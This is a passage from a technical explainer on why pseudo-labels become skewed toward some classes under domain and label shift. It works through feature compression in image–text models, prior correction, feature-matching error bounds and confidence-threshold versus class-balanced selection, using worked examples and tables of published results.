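The error rate is also 0.5, since none of the errors cancel.

The class frequencies also change in this example, which makes the skew larger but does not cause it. In the source, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each nonzero only 10% of the time, which gives label ratios of 9%, 82% and 9%. If the target coordinates were also nonzero 10% of the time, the true ratios would be the same in both domains, but the classifier would still predict 0 for everything. The distance and the error rate would both be 0.18.

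The example is a case of covariate shift, because the label is the same function of the input in both domains. That shared function doesn't help the classifier, because its errors are all on inputs that never occur in the source. It mislabels a target input when $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ differ, in which case $x_3^2$ matches $x_1^2$ but not $x_2^2$.

How often training ends with the wrong rule depends on the learning method. Liu and colleagues analyse a small network that fits the source perfectly with the smallest possible weights. They assume that training picks at random among $d-1$ rules that do this equally well, one for each coordinate from $x_2$ to $x_d$. Only the rule that uses $x_2$ works on the target, so training finds it with probability $1/(d-1)$, or one in ten with eleven coordinates. Real features are rarely interchangeable like this, so the example shows that this failure is possible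 but not how common it is.

### Feature compression in image–text models

Some classifiers learn from pairs of images and captions instead of labelled classes. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million such pairs. To classify an image, CLIP converts the image into an image feature and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", into a text feature. It then picks the class whose text feature is most similar to the image feature. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

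Earlier work found that CLIP's image features already point in similar directions and that corrupting the images brings them closer together. In *CAMA*, Kang and Guo (2026) call this feature compression and show how it can skew the model's predictions.

Let $f_i$ be the feature of image $i$ and $t_k$ the text feature of class $k$, both scaled to length one. Their similarity is the dot product $t_k\cdot f_i$, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. If the image features lie near a common direction $\mu$, also of length one, we can split the similarity into two parts:

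$$t_k\cdot f_i=t_k\cdot\mu+t_k\cdot(f_i-\mu).$$

The first part is the same for every image and favours the class whose text feature is closest to $\mu$, while the second depends on the image. As the features become more compressed, the second part shrinks, so the first increasingly determines the label.

Kang and Guo's first proposition makes this precise for a batch of images. It uses these quantities:

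- $K$ is the number of classes.
- $\varepsilon$ is a distance from $\mu$ within which all the image features in the batch lie, so a small $\varepsilon$ means strong compression.
- $k^*$ is the class whose text feature is most similar to $\mu$.
- $\rho$ is the lead of $k^*$ over the next class at $\mu$, that is, the smallest value of $(t_{k^*}-t_j)\cdot\mu$ over all other classes $j$.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, a small number by which the model divides the similarities before applying softmax.
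- $\bar p_{k^*}$ is the average probability that the model gives to $k^*$ across the batch.

If $\rho>2\varepsilon$, then

$$\bar p_{k^*}\;\ge\;1-(K-1)\,e^{-(\rho-2\varepsilon)/\tau}.$$

At the common direction, the similarity for class $k^*$ exceeds that for every other class by at least $\rho$. An actual image's feature is within $\varepsilon$ of this direction, and text features have length one, so each similarity changes by at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, $k^*$ loses $\varepsilon$ and another class gains $\varepsilon$, which leaves a margin of at least $\rho-2\varepsilon$. After division by $\tau$, softmax gives each other class at most $e^{-(\rho-2\varepsilon)/\tau}$ times the probability of $k^*$. Since there are $K-1$ other classes, $k^*$ has probability at least $1-(K-1)e^{-(\rho-2\varepsilon)/\tau}$.

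For example, with ten classes, a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.10 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, the exponent is $-(0.10-0.04)/0.01=-6$, and $9e^{-6}$ is about 0.022. The model therefore gives $k^*$ an average probability of at least 0.978, whatever the images show.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.04 instead, the exponent is −2 and the lower bound is negative, so it no longer restricts the average probability. But $k^*$ still leads by at least 0.02 on every image, so the model labels all of them $k^*$. Hard pseudo-labels can therefore all be the same class even when soft ones are only partly skewed.

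Measured features are not this compressed. Kang and Guo tested CLIP on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 in which the ten classes are equally common. At the highest noise severity, CLIP still labelled 38% of the images correctly. If $\rho>2\varepsilon$ had held across the whole test set, CLIP would have given every image the same label, and its accuracy would have been 10%.

The similarity between image features also shows that the proposition describes an extreme case. The average cosine between the features of pairs of noisy images was 0.92, which implies that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 0.29 for any choice of $\mu$, so $k^*$ would need a lead of more than 0.57. The proposition explains which class gains from compression but does not predict how large the skew will be on real images. Kang and Guo note that weaker compression concentrates the predictions only partly.

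### How widespread compression is

Kang and Guo measured compression in seven image–text models that differ in architecture, training data or training method. The average cosine similarity between image features rose for every model under each of the 15 types of corruption, on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100-C, averaged over the corruptions.

| Model | Clean images | Corrupted images |
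|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| SigLIP | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| CLIP RN50 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| CLIP RN101 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The change in average cosine within each model is more informative than the differences between models. CLIP RN101 has about the same average cosine on clean images as CLIP ViT-B/16 has on corrupted ones. A high cosine alone does not imply skewed predictions, because the skew also depends on how the text features are arranged around the common direction.

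The evidence linking compression to skew is narrower. When Kang and Guo added increasing amounts of noise to CIFAR-10 images, CLIP ViT-B/16's features became more compressed and its predictions more concentrated on one class. Across the 15 corruptions, the model also lost more accuracy where the features were more compressed (correlation 0.91). The average cosine was between 0.82 and 0.85 for weather effects and most kinds of blur, and between 0.90 and 0.92 for noise.

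This correlation does not prove that compression causes the loss of accuracy. Severe noise also destroys visual detail, which would make images harder to classify even if their features stayed spread out. For the other six models, Kang and Guo's tables give the share of the most-predicted class only after adaptation, when further training had already affected it. Compression under corruption is well established for this kind of model, but there is less evidence about how much it skews predictions before adaptation.

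### Skew without domain shift

Domain shift isn't the only cause of skewed pseudo-labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, found skew in two settings with balanced classes.

When Wang and colleagues used CLIP to label the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, it assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times as many as the class contains, so at most about a third of those labels could have been correct. They also found skewed predictions on five other datasets, including satellite images, handwritten digits and photographs of food.

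Domain shift could still be the cause despite these results. Wang and colleagues describe CLIP's training data as approximately balanced, but they treat ImageNet as a different domain from that data. Balanced classes rule out one kind of shift, but the images and the way text describes them may still differ.

Wang and colleagues' other setting, which uses FixMatch, is a better test. FixMatch learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. It makes a slightly altered copy and a heavily altered copy of each unlabelled image. If the model's prediction for the slightly altered copy is confident enough, FixMatch uses it as a pseudo-label for training on the heavily altered copy. They ran FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labelled images per class. The labelled and unlabelled images came from the same dataset, and both sets were balanced.

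The model's predicted probabilities, averaged over all the unlabelled images, were far higher for some classes than for others, especially early in training. This experiment had no domain shift, so skew can occur without it.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the skew to similarity between classes. To test this for CLIP, they averaged the image features of each ImageNet class to find its centre. They then took the ten classes that CLIP predicted most often and the ten it predicted least often, and compared each class's centre with those of its nine most similar classes. The rarely predicted classes generally had closer neighbours. In their FixMatch experiments, the model mistook some classes mainly for one or two others, and often labelled ships as planes, for example.

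The similarity between two classes can explain why the model confuses them, but because similarity is symmetric, it can't explain why the model predicts one of them too often. If the model mistook ships for planes as often as planes for ships, the errors would cancel and leave the class ratios unchanged. The direction of the errors must depend on something else, likely the position of the decision boundary.

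### Four labels or a thousand

The FixMatch result seems to conflict with the control experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which a model trained on 1,000 labelled photographs per class predicted the classes in almost their true ratios. A plausible explanation is the number of labelled examples, because a model with few examples may put the boundary between classes in the wrong place.

Consider again two equally common classes whose features have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the model places the boundary halfway between the averages of the labelled examples from each class. With $n$ labelled examples per class, the boundary typically misses the true midpoint by $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 0.35 with four examples and 0.02 with a thousand. The table gives the share of examples that the model assigns to the over-predicted class when the boundary is off by $1/\sqrt{2n}$. The true share is 50%.

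| Distance between the class means | 4 labels per class | 1,000 labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 58.6% | 50.5% |
| 6 standard deviations | 50.2% | 50.0% |

A noticeable skew appears only when the classes are similar and labels are scarce. With few labels, the decision boundary is likely to be misplaced, and when classes are similar, many examples lie close enough to it to be affected. Which class gains predictions depends on which examples were labelled, so a different set of four could reverse the skew. This reconciles the two findings.

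Moving the boundary to the right has the same effect as moving both clusters to the left by the same distance, so skew from scarce labels can look the same as skew from domain shift. More source labels should reduce skew from scarce labels but may not reduce skew from domain shift. In the VisDA experiment, 1,000 labelled renderings per class still left a clear skew on photographs. CLIP's skew is closer to skew from domain shift, because its class boundaries come from text features and not from labelled ImageNet images.

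The two experiments also differ in ways other than the number of labels. Liu and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet, which already had useful features for recognising everyday objects. Their control experiment counted the predictions of a model trained only on true labels, whereas FixMatch also trains on its own pseudo-labels and can reinforce early mistakes. The comparison therefore supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the number of labels. The control experiment also had only twelve classes, most of them easy to tell apart. A dataset with hundreds of similar classes might need far more labels to achieve such a close match.

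## How changes in class frequency skew the predicted classes

Predicted class ratios can be wrong even if every class looks the same in the source and the target. A classifier learns both what each class looks like and how common it is in the source. Under label shift, class frequencies are different in the target, which can bias the classifier's predictions towards classes that are more common in the source than in the target.

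### Class frequencies inside the probabilities

Let $\pi^s_k$ be the frequency of class $k$ in the source, and $p(x\mid k)$ the distribution of inputs within that class. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a source input $x$ belongs to class $k$ is

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\pi^s_k\,p(x\mid k)}{\sum_j \pi^s_j\,p(x\mid j)}.$$

Training with cross-entropy pushes the softmax values towards these probabilities, so the source frequencies become part of the model's output. Dividing the probability of one class by that of another shows their effect:

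$$\frac{p(k\mid x)}{p(j\mid x)}=\frac{\pi^s_k}{\pi^s_j}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid k)}{p(x\mid j)}.$$

The last fraction measures the evidence from the input, while the ratio of frequencies is the same for every input. Suppose the source has nine times as many cars as trucks. If a blurry image fits both classes equally well, the model gives "car" a probability of 0.9 and "truck" 0.1.

The source class frequencies in effect add $\ln\pi^s_k$ to the score of class $k$. This term is a fixed bonus or penalty, like the one that a shared drift in the features produces, except that it was correct in the source domain. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, identify this term as a cause of noisy pseudo-labels, because the classifier's output follows the source frequencies more closely than the target's.

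### Two overlapping classes

Suppose the inputs of a negative class follow a normal distribution with mean −1, and those of a positive class a normal distribution with mean 1. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the positive density to the negative density at $x$ is

$$\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2}}=e^{2x}.$$

The decision boundary lies where the two classes are equally probable, which gives

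$$x^*=\tfrac12\ln\frac{\pi^s_-}{\pi^s_+}.$$

When the classes are equally frequent, the boundary is at 0. If 90% of the source is negative, the boundary moves to $\tfrac12\ln 9=1.10$, beyond the mean of the positive class. This is the best possible boundary for that source, with an error rate of 7.0%, compared with 15.9% for a boundary at 0. The table shows what happens when the class frequencies then change.

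| | 90/10 source, 50/50 target | 50/50 source, 90/10 target |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 1.10 | 0 |
| Positives labelled negative | 53.9% | 15.9% |
| Negatives labelled positive | 1.8% | 15.9% |
| True positive share | 50% | 10% |
| Predicted positive share | 23.9% | 22.7% |
| Error rate | 27.9% | 15.9% |

The predicted share in the first column is $0.5\times0.461+0.5\times0.018=0.239$. The total variation distance is 0.26 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. In both cases the predicted share lies between the source and target frequencies.

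The second case is common in medicine. In a case-control study, researchers may recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, and a model trained on this data is then used in a population where the disease is rare.

Source frequencies matter only where classes overlap. If the means were −3 and 3, the classes would barely overlap. A 90/10 source would then move the boundary by only 0.37, and the model would label 49.8% of a balanced target as positive. Class overlap probably contributed to the skew that Liu and colleagues found on VisDA when they changed only the class frequencies.

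### Replacing the source frequencies

If we know the target frequencies $\pi_k$, we can correct the output without retraining the model. Under label shift $p(x\mid k)$ is the same in both domains, so we only need to divide out the old frequencies and multiply by the new ones:

$$q(k\mid x)=\frac{\dfrac{\pi_k}{\pi^s_k}\,p(k\mid x)}{\sum_j \dfrac{\pi_j}{\pi^s_j}\,p(j\mid x)}.$$

For example, the model trained on the 90/10 source gives an input at $x=1$ a probability of 0.451 for "positive" and 0.549 for "negative". For a balanced target, we multiply the positive probability by $0.5/0.1=5$ and the negative probability by $0.5/0.9=0.556$, which gives 2.254 and 0.305. Dividing by their sum gives a positive probability of 0.88. The label changes from negative to positive, and the decision boundary moves from $x=1.10$ to $x=0$.

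In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker tested the formula on an artificial dataset with two overlapping classes. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each class, then tested it on sets of 1,000 examples with different class frequencies. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs for some of these sets, with the correction based on the true target frequencies.

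| True share of the first class | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 89.2% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 92.0% |

The benefit grew with the size of the change. At a share of 10%, the correction removed about two-fifths of the errors. This is a favourable test because the inputs within each class did not change and the class frequencies were known. In practice, these frequencies usually have to be estimated.

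The formula is still in use. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) describes adapting a trained classifier to label shift by reweighting its output. But the result depends on how accurate the classifier's probabilities are, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often over-confident and need calibration first.

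Over-confidence that does not reduce accuracy on the source can still skew the labels on the target. Suppose a model trained on the 50/50 source doubles every difference in scores, so that its probability ratio is $e^{4x}$ instead of $e^{2x}$. Its boundary is still at 0, so its source labels don't change. After reweighting for a 90/10 target, however, the boundary moves to 0.55 when it should move to 1.10. The model then labels 12.2% of the target as positive, compared with 6.2% for the calibrated model, and its error rate is 8.7% instead of 7.0%.

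Even a model calibrated on the source needs to be corrected for the change in class frequency. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which 50% of the source and 80% of the target are positive. An input with a positive probability of 0.5 in the source then has a positive probability of 0.8 in the target.

The correction divides the model's outputs by the class frequencies used in training, which may differ from those in the source dataset. Garg and colleagues, for instance, resample the source data so that all classes are equally common, so they only need to multiply the outputs by the estimated target frequencies.

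If the inputs within classes also change, the formula is no longer exact, and a full correction can be risky. To avoid overcorrecting, Sun and colleagues use class weights that increase with $\pi_k/\pi^s_k$ but always lie between 0.4 and 0.67. With a 50/50 source and a 90/10 target, these weights would move the boundary only to 0.10 and reduce the predicted positive share from 22.7% to 20.4%. Limiting the weights protects against bad estimates, but it leaves most of the skew in place if the estimates are good.

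### Hard labels after the correction

Even a perfect correction does not make the hard labels match the true class ratios. When a model trained on the 50/50 source is corrected for a 90/10 target, its boundary is at 1.10, and it labels only 6.2% of examples as positive, while the true share is 10%. The table compares the hard-label share with the average positive probability, which is the share that soft labels would give.

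| | Share of hard labels | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before reweighting | 22.7% | 28.0% |
| After reweighting | 6.2% | 10.0% |

The average is exactly right after reweighting because the probabilities are then correct for the target. Averaging them over all target inputs gives the overall probability of the class:

$$\int q(x)\,q(+\mid x)\,dx=\pi_+ .$$

Hard labels understate the rare class's share because the model assigns most of the uncertain inputs, where the classes overlap, to the common class. In the example, positives mislabeled as negative make up 5.4% of the data and negatives mislabeled as positive make up only 1.6%, so the predicted share of positives is 3.8 points too low. If the inputs carried no information about the class, the best hard labels would all be negative, while the average predicted probability of a positive would still be 10%.

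Some class skew comes from choosing the most probable class, not from domain shift. A model trained on the 90/10 source has the same boundary of 1.10 and predicts 6.2% positives on new data from that source, where 10% are positive. This effect can be small when classes are equally common and easy to tell apart, as in the VisDA control experiment. On imbalanced data, we should compare the target skew with the skew on held-out source data before attributing all of it to domain shift.

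Moving the boundary to 0.72 would remove this remaining skew by labeling exactly 10% of the target as positive, but it would also raise the error rate from 7.0% to 7.8%. The most accurate hard labels therefore don't have the correct class ratios.

Soft labels alone do not correct the skew. Before reweighting, the average probability was 28.0%, further from the true class frequency than the hard-label estimate.

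### Why matching the features does not help

A popular approach to domain shift is to train the feature extractor so that source and target features have the same distribution. One well-known method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), adds a discriminator network that learns to distinguish source features from target features, while the feature extractor learns to make them indistinguishable. The classifier trains on the labelled source features at the same time.

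Aligning the source and target feature distributions can bring drifted clusters back to the correct side of the boundary, but it causes new errors if the class frequencies differ. Suppose 10% of the source and 50% of the target are positive. If the features have identical distributions, the classifier must predict the same class ratios in both domains. A classifier that makes no errors on the source therefore predicts 10% positives on the target, so at least 40% of the target labels are wrong.

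The general result follows from the triangle inequality. Let $r^s$ and $r$ be the predicted ratios in the source and target, and $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_t$ the error rates. Going from the true source ratios to the true target ratios by way of the predicted ones gives

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi^s,\pi)\le d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi^s,r^s)+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(r^s,r)+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(r,\pi).$$

The middle term is zero when the features match. The other two terms are the class skew in each domain, which can never exceed the error rate there. Therefore

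$$\varepsilon_s+\varepsilon_t\ge d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi^s,\pi).$$

If the features match only partly, the middle term can be as large as the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, so we have to subtract that distance from the right-hand side. The minimum error therefore rises as the features match more closely.

In the example with two normal distributions, matching the source and target feature distributions would do more harm than leaving the inputs unchanged. The model trained on the 90/10 source has an error rate of 7.0% on the source and 27.9% on the balanced target, which add up to 34.9%. With perfectly matched features, the two error rates would add up to at least 40% for any classifier.

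Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this bound for two groups of people instead of two domains. They also tested it by training a network to predict from US census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. Both groups had labels, so this was not domain adaptation. The strongest matching they tried cut the gap between the predicted rates for men and women from 18.9 to 2.8 percentage points, but the sum of the two groups' error rates rose from 27.5% to 36.0%.

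The corresponding bound for domain adaptation comes from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$, another measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$\varepsilon_s+\varepsilon_t\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\pi^s,\pi)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{source features},\text{target features})\big)^2 .$$

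The proof uses the predicted ratios in the same way, then applies the fact that the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance is at most the total variation distance, which loosens the bound. For class ratios of 90/10 and 50/50 with matched features, this bound gives a minimum total error of only 7.3%, compared with 40% from the total variation bound. When the features match exactly, the total variation bound is always at least as strong. Zhao and colleagues prove their version for two classes, and Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues extend it to any number of classes in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020).

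Matching can fail even when class frequencies are equal. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which both domains are split 50/50 and the features match perfectly, but each target class is aligned with the opposite source class. A classifier that makes no errors on the source then mislabels every target example. Both bounds and the class skew are zero in this case.

### Experiments with matched features

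Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer between three digit datasets whose class frequencies differ. In the four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations and then gradually fell, although source accuracy kept improving. The decline was stronger when they removed 70% of the images of digits 0 to 4 from one source dataset.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues made a similar change to several datasets, keeping only 30% of the source images in the first half of the classes. They compared DANN with a version that first weights each class in the source data by its estimated ratio of target to source frequency. If the features within each class are the same in both domains, the reweighted source has the same feature distribution as the target, so matching them no longer forces the classifier to make errors. The table gives target accuracy.

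| Dataset | Source | No adaptation | DANN | DANN with reweighted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Original | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| Digits | Reduced | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% |
| VisDA | Original | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% |
| VisDA | Reduced | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% |
| Office-Home | Original | 56.4% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Office-Home | Reduced | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% |

On VisDA, DANN lost nine points when the source class frequencies changed, while the unadapted model lost nothing, so the smaller amount of training data can't explain DANN's loss. On Office-Home, the unadapted model did lose five points, so the smaller amount of data probably contributed there.

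In a further test on the reduced digits, using the true class frequencies to reweight only the matching term raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while reweighting only the classification term raised it to 84.5%. This suggests that the matching step itself is the source of the problem. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that ordinary matching merges classes that are more common in the target into classes that are less common there, as the 10% and 50% example would require.

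These figures probably understate the damage. Tachet des Combes and colleagues report each run's highest test accuracy during training, which hides DANN's later decline. Finding that peak also requires target labels, which a real application would not have.

In *Class-imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, Tan, Peng and Saenko (2019) tested ten adaptation methods on tasks where both the images and the class frequencies changed, and eight of them often did worse than no adaptation. Garg and colleagues later found similar failures beyond feature matching, in self-training and test-time adaptation. The lower bound covers those methods only if they also make the feature distributions match, so their failures need a different explanation.

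## Selecting pseudo-labels by confidence and by class quota

Instead of changing the features, many self-training methods train on only some of the pseudo-labels. The usual rule is a confidence threshold, which keeps a label only if the model's highest softmax value is at least $\tau$. FixMatch, for example, applies this loss to a batch of $m$ unlabelled images:

$$L_u=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\big[\max_c f(x_j)_c\ge\tau\big]\;\ell\big(f(x_j'),\hat y_j\big).$$

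Here $x_j$ is the slightly altered copy of an image and $x_j'$ is the heavily altered one. The bracketed term is 1 if the confidence reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, so images below the threshold have no effect on training.

The rationale for selecting pseudo-labels by confidence depends on calibration. If the model's probabilities are correct, each label kept at a threshold of 0.95 has at least a 95% chance of being right.

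Some methods instead keep the predictions with the lowest entropy, $-\sum_c f(x)_c\ln f(x)_c$. This ranks predictions in the same order as confidence when there are two classes, but the order can differ when there are more. For example, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

### Correct labels and correct class ratios

Selection can aim for labels that are mostly correct and for labels in the right class ratios. A confidence threshold addresses only the first aim. If a model were certain about cars and unsure about everything else, a high threshold would keep only accurate car labels and exclude every other class.

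The two overlapping classes from the previous section show the conflict. A model learns from source data that is 90% negative, then labels target data that is half positive.

| Threshold | Share of target kept | Accuracy of kept labels | Labelled positive | Truly positive among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 72.1% | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.80 | 70.7% | 80.3% | 15.3% | 34.7% |
| 0.95 | 43.9% | 90.3% | 6.6% | 16.3% |
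| 0.99 | 22.2% | 96.9% | 1.9% | 5.0% |

As the confidence threshold rises, the selected pseudo-labels become more accurate, but the positive class almost disappears from them. A threshold of 0.95 requires odds of 19 to 1. Because the model's prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of "negative", an input is labelled negative if it is at least about 2.1 times as likely under the negative class as under the positive class, but it is labelled positive only if it is at least 171 times as likely under the positive class.

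At a confidence threshold of 0.95, 6.6% of the kept labels are positive, compared with 50% of the target data, yet fewer than 10% of the kept labels are wrong. Most of this 43-point gap arises because the threshold discards positive examples, not because the model mislabels them. The gap therefore doesn't contradict the lower bound on the error rate, which compares the predicted and true class ratios of the same examples.

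The discarded class also has the more accurate labels. Without a threshold, 96% of the positive labels are correct, compared with 65% of the negative ones. *CReST* (2021) describes the same pattern in a FixMatch model trained on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. The model correctly labeled few of the images in the small classes, but its predictions of those classes were usually correct.

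A confidence threshold can skew the pseudo-labels even without domain shift. If the target has the same 90/10 class frequencies as the source, a threshold of 0.95 reduces the share of positives among the hard labels from 6.2% to 0.9%, although 98.7% of the kept labels are correct.

### How well confidence identifies wrong labels

In 2021, Liu and colleagues used VisDA to test whether confidence and entropy can still separate correct pseudo-labels from wrong ones under domain shift. For each threshold, they computed the share of correct labels kept and the share of wrong labels kept. Plotting one share against the other for all thresholds gives a ROC curve.

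The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct pseudo-label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Liu and colleagues found an area of 0.89 when source and target came from the same distribution and 0.78 under domain shift. The wrong pseudo-label therefore had the higher confidence in about 11% of such pairs without shift and 22% with it.

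An area of 0.78 is still far better than chance, but it understates the practical problem because it doesn't depend on how many labels are wrong to begin with. Suppose a threshold keeps 70% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones. If 10% of all labels are wrong, about 3% of the kept labels are wrong. If half of all labels are wrong, as is roughly true for an unadapted model on VisDA, about 22% of the kept labels are wrong.

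The area also doesn't measure class ratios, because it pools the labels of all classes. Choosing a good threshold is difficult too. Liu and colleagues describe thresholds as brittle and say they take a lot of effort to tune for each new task. Tuning them properly would also require the target labels that self-training is meant to avoid needing.

### Higher thresholds on CLIP's predictions

CLIP's labels for ImageNet are skewed toward some classes even before any selection. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that raising the confidence threshold made the class counts more unequal. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 60 of the 1,000 classes had no labels left.

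They nevertheless got their best results with high thresholds. They trained a new classifier, starting from the CLIP labels that passed the threshold and using a method that counteracts the skew during training. Its accuracy on ImageNet was:

| Threshold | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.9% | 63.2% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 67.7% | 67.7% |

A low threshold gives more even class counts but lets in many wrong labels. In this experiment, accurate labels helped more than balanced ones when a separate correction dealt with the imbalance. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison without that correction, so the experiment doesn't show which threshold would be best for ordinary self-training.

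### Calibration under domain shift

Temperature scaling, the standard calibration method, may not fix thresholds that fail because confidence is unreliable. It divides all scores by one number, chosen so that the probabilities fit a labelled sample. Under domain shift, the only labelled sample comes from the source, so the number may not suit the target.

*DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much source calibration helps in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. In one test, which adapted a network from video-game scenes to street photographs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.6 percentage points. A temperature fitted on the source reduced it only to 10.3, while a network trained on labelled target photographs had a gap of 6.3. When the shift was from clear weather to fog, night, rain and snow, source calibration reduced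 the gap from 22.8 points to 20.2.

Even a well-chosen temperature can't remove a bias towards one class, because it never changes which class has the highest score. With two classes, it also keeps the examples in the same order by confidence, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. The model in the two-class example is already perfectly calibrated on its source, but on the target, only 90% of the negative labels it keeps at a threshold of 0.95 are correct.

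Soft labels can avoid a cutoff by letting an uncertain example contribute a little to several classes. But when Li and colleagues replaced hard labels with uncalibrated soft ones, the network's score fell from 68.3% to 61.3%. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area, averaged over classes. Calibrating the soft labels with a second network raised the score to 67.5%, and using hard and calibrated soft labels together raised it to 69.4%.

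Li and colleagues attribute most of the original drop to poor calibration, and the recovery is consistent with this. Their theoretical argument is weaker. They show that calibrated soft labels are equivalent on average to labels drawn at random from the class probabilities. But a hard label is always the most probable class, so soft and hard labels can train a network differently even with perfect calibration.

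### The preference for easy examples

Training on a confident pseudo-label can change the model very little, even when the label is correct. If the model already gives the labelled class a probability of 0.95, the cross-entropy loss is only about 0.05. FixMatch reduces this problem by training on a heavily altered copy of each example, on which the model is usually less certain.

*De-Simplifying Pseudo Labels to Enhancing Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of the problem in object detectors, which locate and classify objects in an image. The researchers adapted a detector from photographs to comics and compared two versions of self-training, one of which updated the pseudo-labels more often. The more frequent updates clearly improved the labels but not the detector, which scored 46.1% with them and 46.5% without them.

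They found that a large share of the correctly labelled objects had a loss below 0.3, and that this share stayed high as the labels improved. They call this "simple-label bias". Their remedy merges new predictions with stored ones, adds small perturbations that make the images harder, and gives less weight to the positions of uncertain objects. It raised the score to 51.1%. Because the remedy makes three changes, the gain doesn't prove that easy examples were the whole problem, but the first comparison shows that more accurate labels need not produce a better model.

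When some classes are easier than others, a single confidence threshold fills the training set with examples from the easy classes. A common response is to select pseudo-labels separately within each class.

### Class-balanced self-training

The best-known method of this kind comes from Zou, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation via Class-Balanced Self-Training*. They wanted to stop large classes from gradually taking over the pseudo-labels. The following year, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Regularized Self-Training*, restated the procedure in a form that also covers image classification. Each round works as follows:

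1. Run the model on every target example, and record the predicted class and its confidence.
2. For each class $k$, rank the examples predicted as $k$ by confidence. Set the threshold $\lambda_k$ so that the top portion $p$ of them lies above it.
3. For each example, divide the probability of every class by that class's threshold, and pick the class with the largest result. Keep the label if the probability exceeds the threshold, and otherwise leave the example out.
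4. Retrain the model on the source data and the kept labels, then increase $p$ and start again.

A single number $p$ thus produces a separate threshold for each class. If the model's confidence is usually very high for cars but rarely high for trucks, the thresholds might be 0.90 for "car" and 0.40 for "truck".

The division in step 3 can also change labels. Suppose an image has a probability of 0.55 for "car" and 0.45 for "truck". Dividing by the thresholds gives 0.61 and 1.13, so the method labels the image as a truck, although "car" has the higher probability. This moves some labels towards classes on which the model has low confidence. The change helps if domain shift has lowered the scores of real trucks, but it adds errors if the scores are low because the images show something else.

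### Equal fractions and equal numbers

Unless selection also changes the labels, taking the same fraction of every predicted class preserves the predicted class ratios. If the model labels 68% of the target as cars, 68% of the selected labels are cars. This quota prevents selection from adding to the skew in the predictions, but it doesn't correct that skew. Taking the same *number* from every class gives each class an equal share of the selected labels, which is correct only if the classes are equally common in the target.

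The table compares three selection rules on the two-class example, each keeping 20% of the target data. The first keeps the most confident labels overall. The second keeps the most confident fifth of each predicted class, and the third keeps equal numbers from both classes.

| | 90/10 source, 50/50 target: labelled positive | Accuracy | 50/50 source, 90/10 target: labelled positive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
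| All labels | 23.9% | 72.1% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| One threshold | 1.6% | 97.3% | 10.9% | 98.9% |
| Equal fraction | 23.9% | 98.5% | 22.7% | 95.6% |
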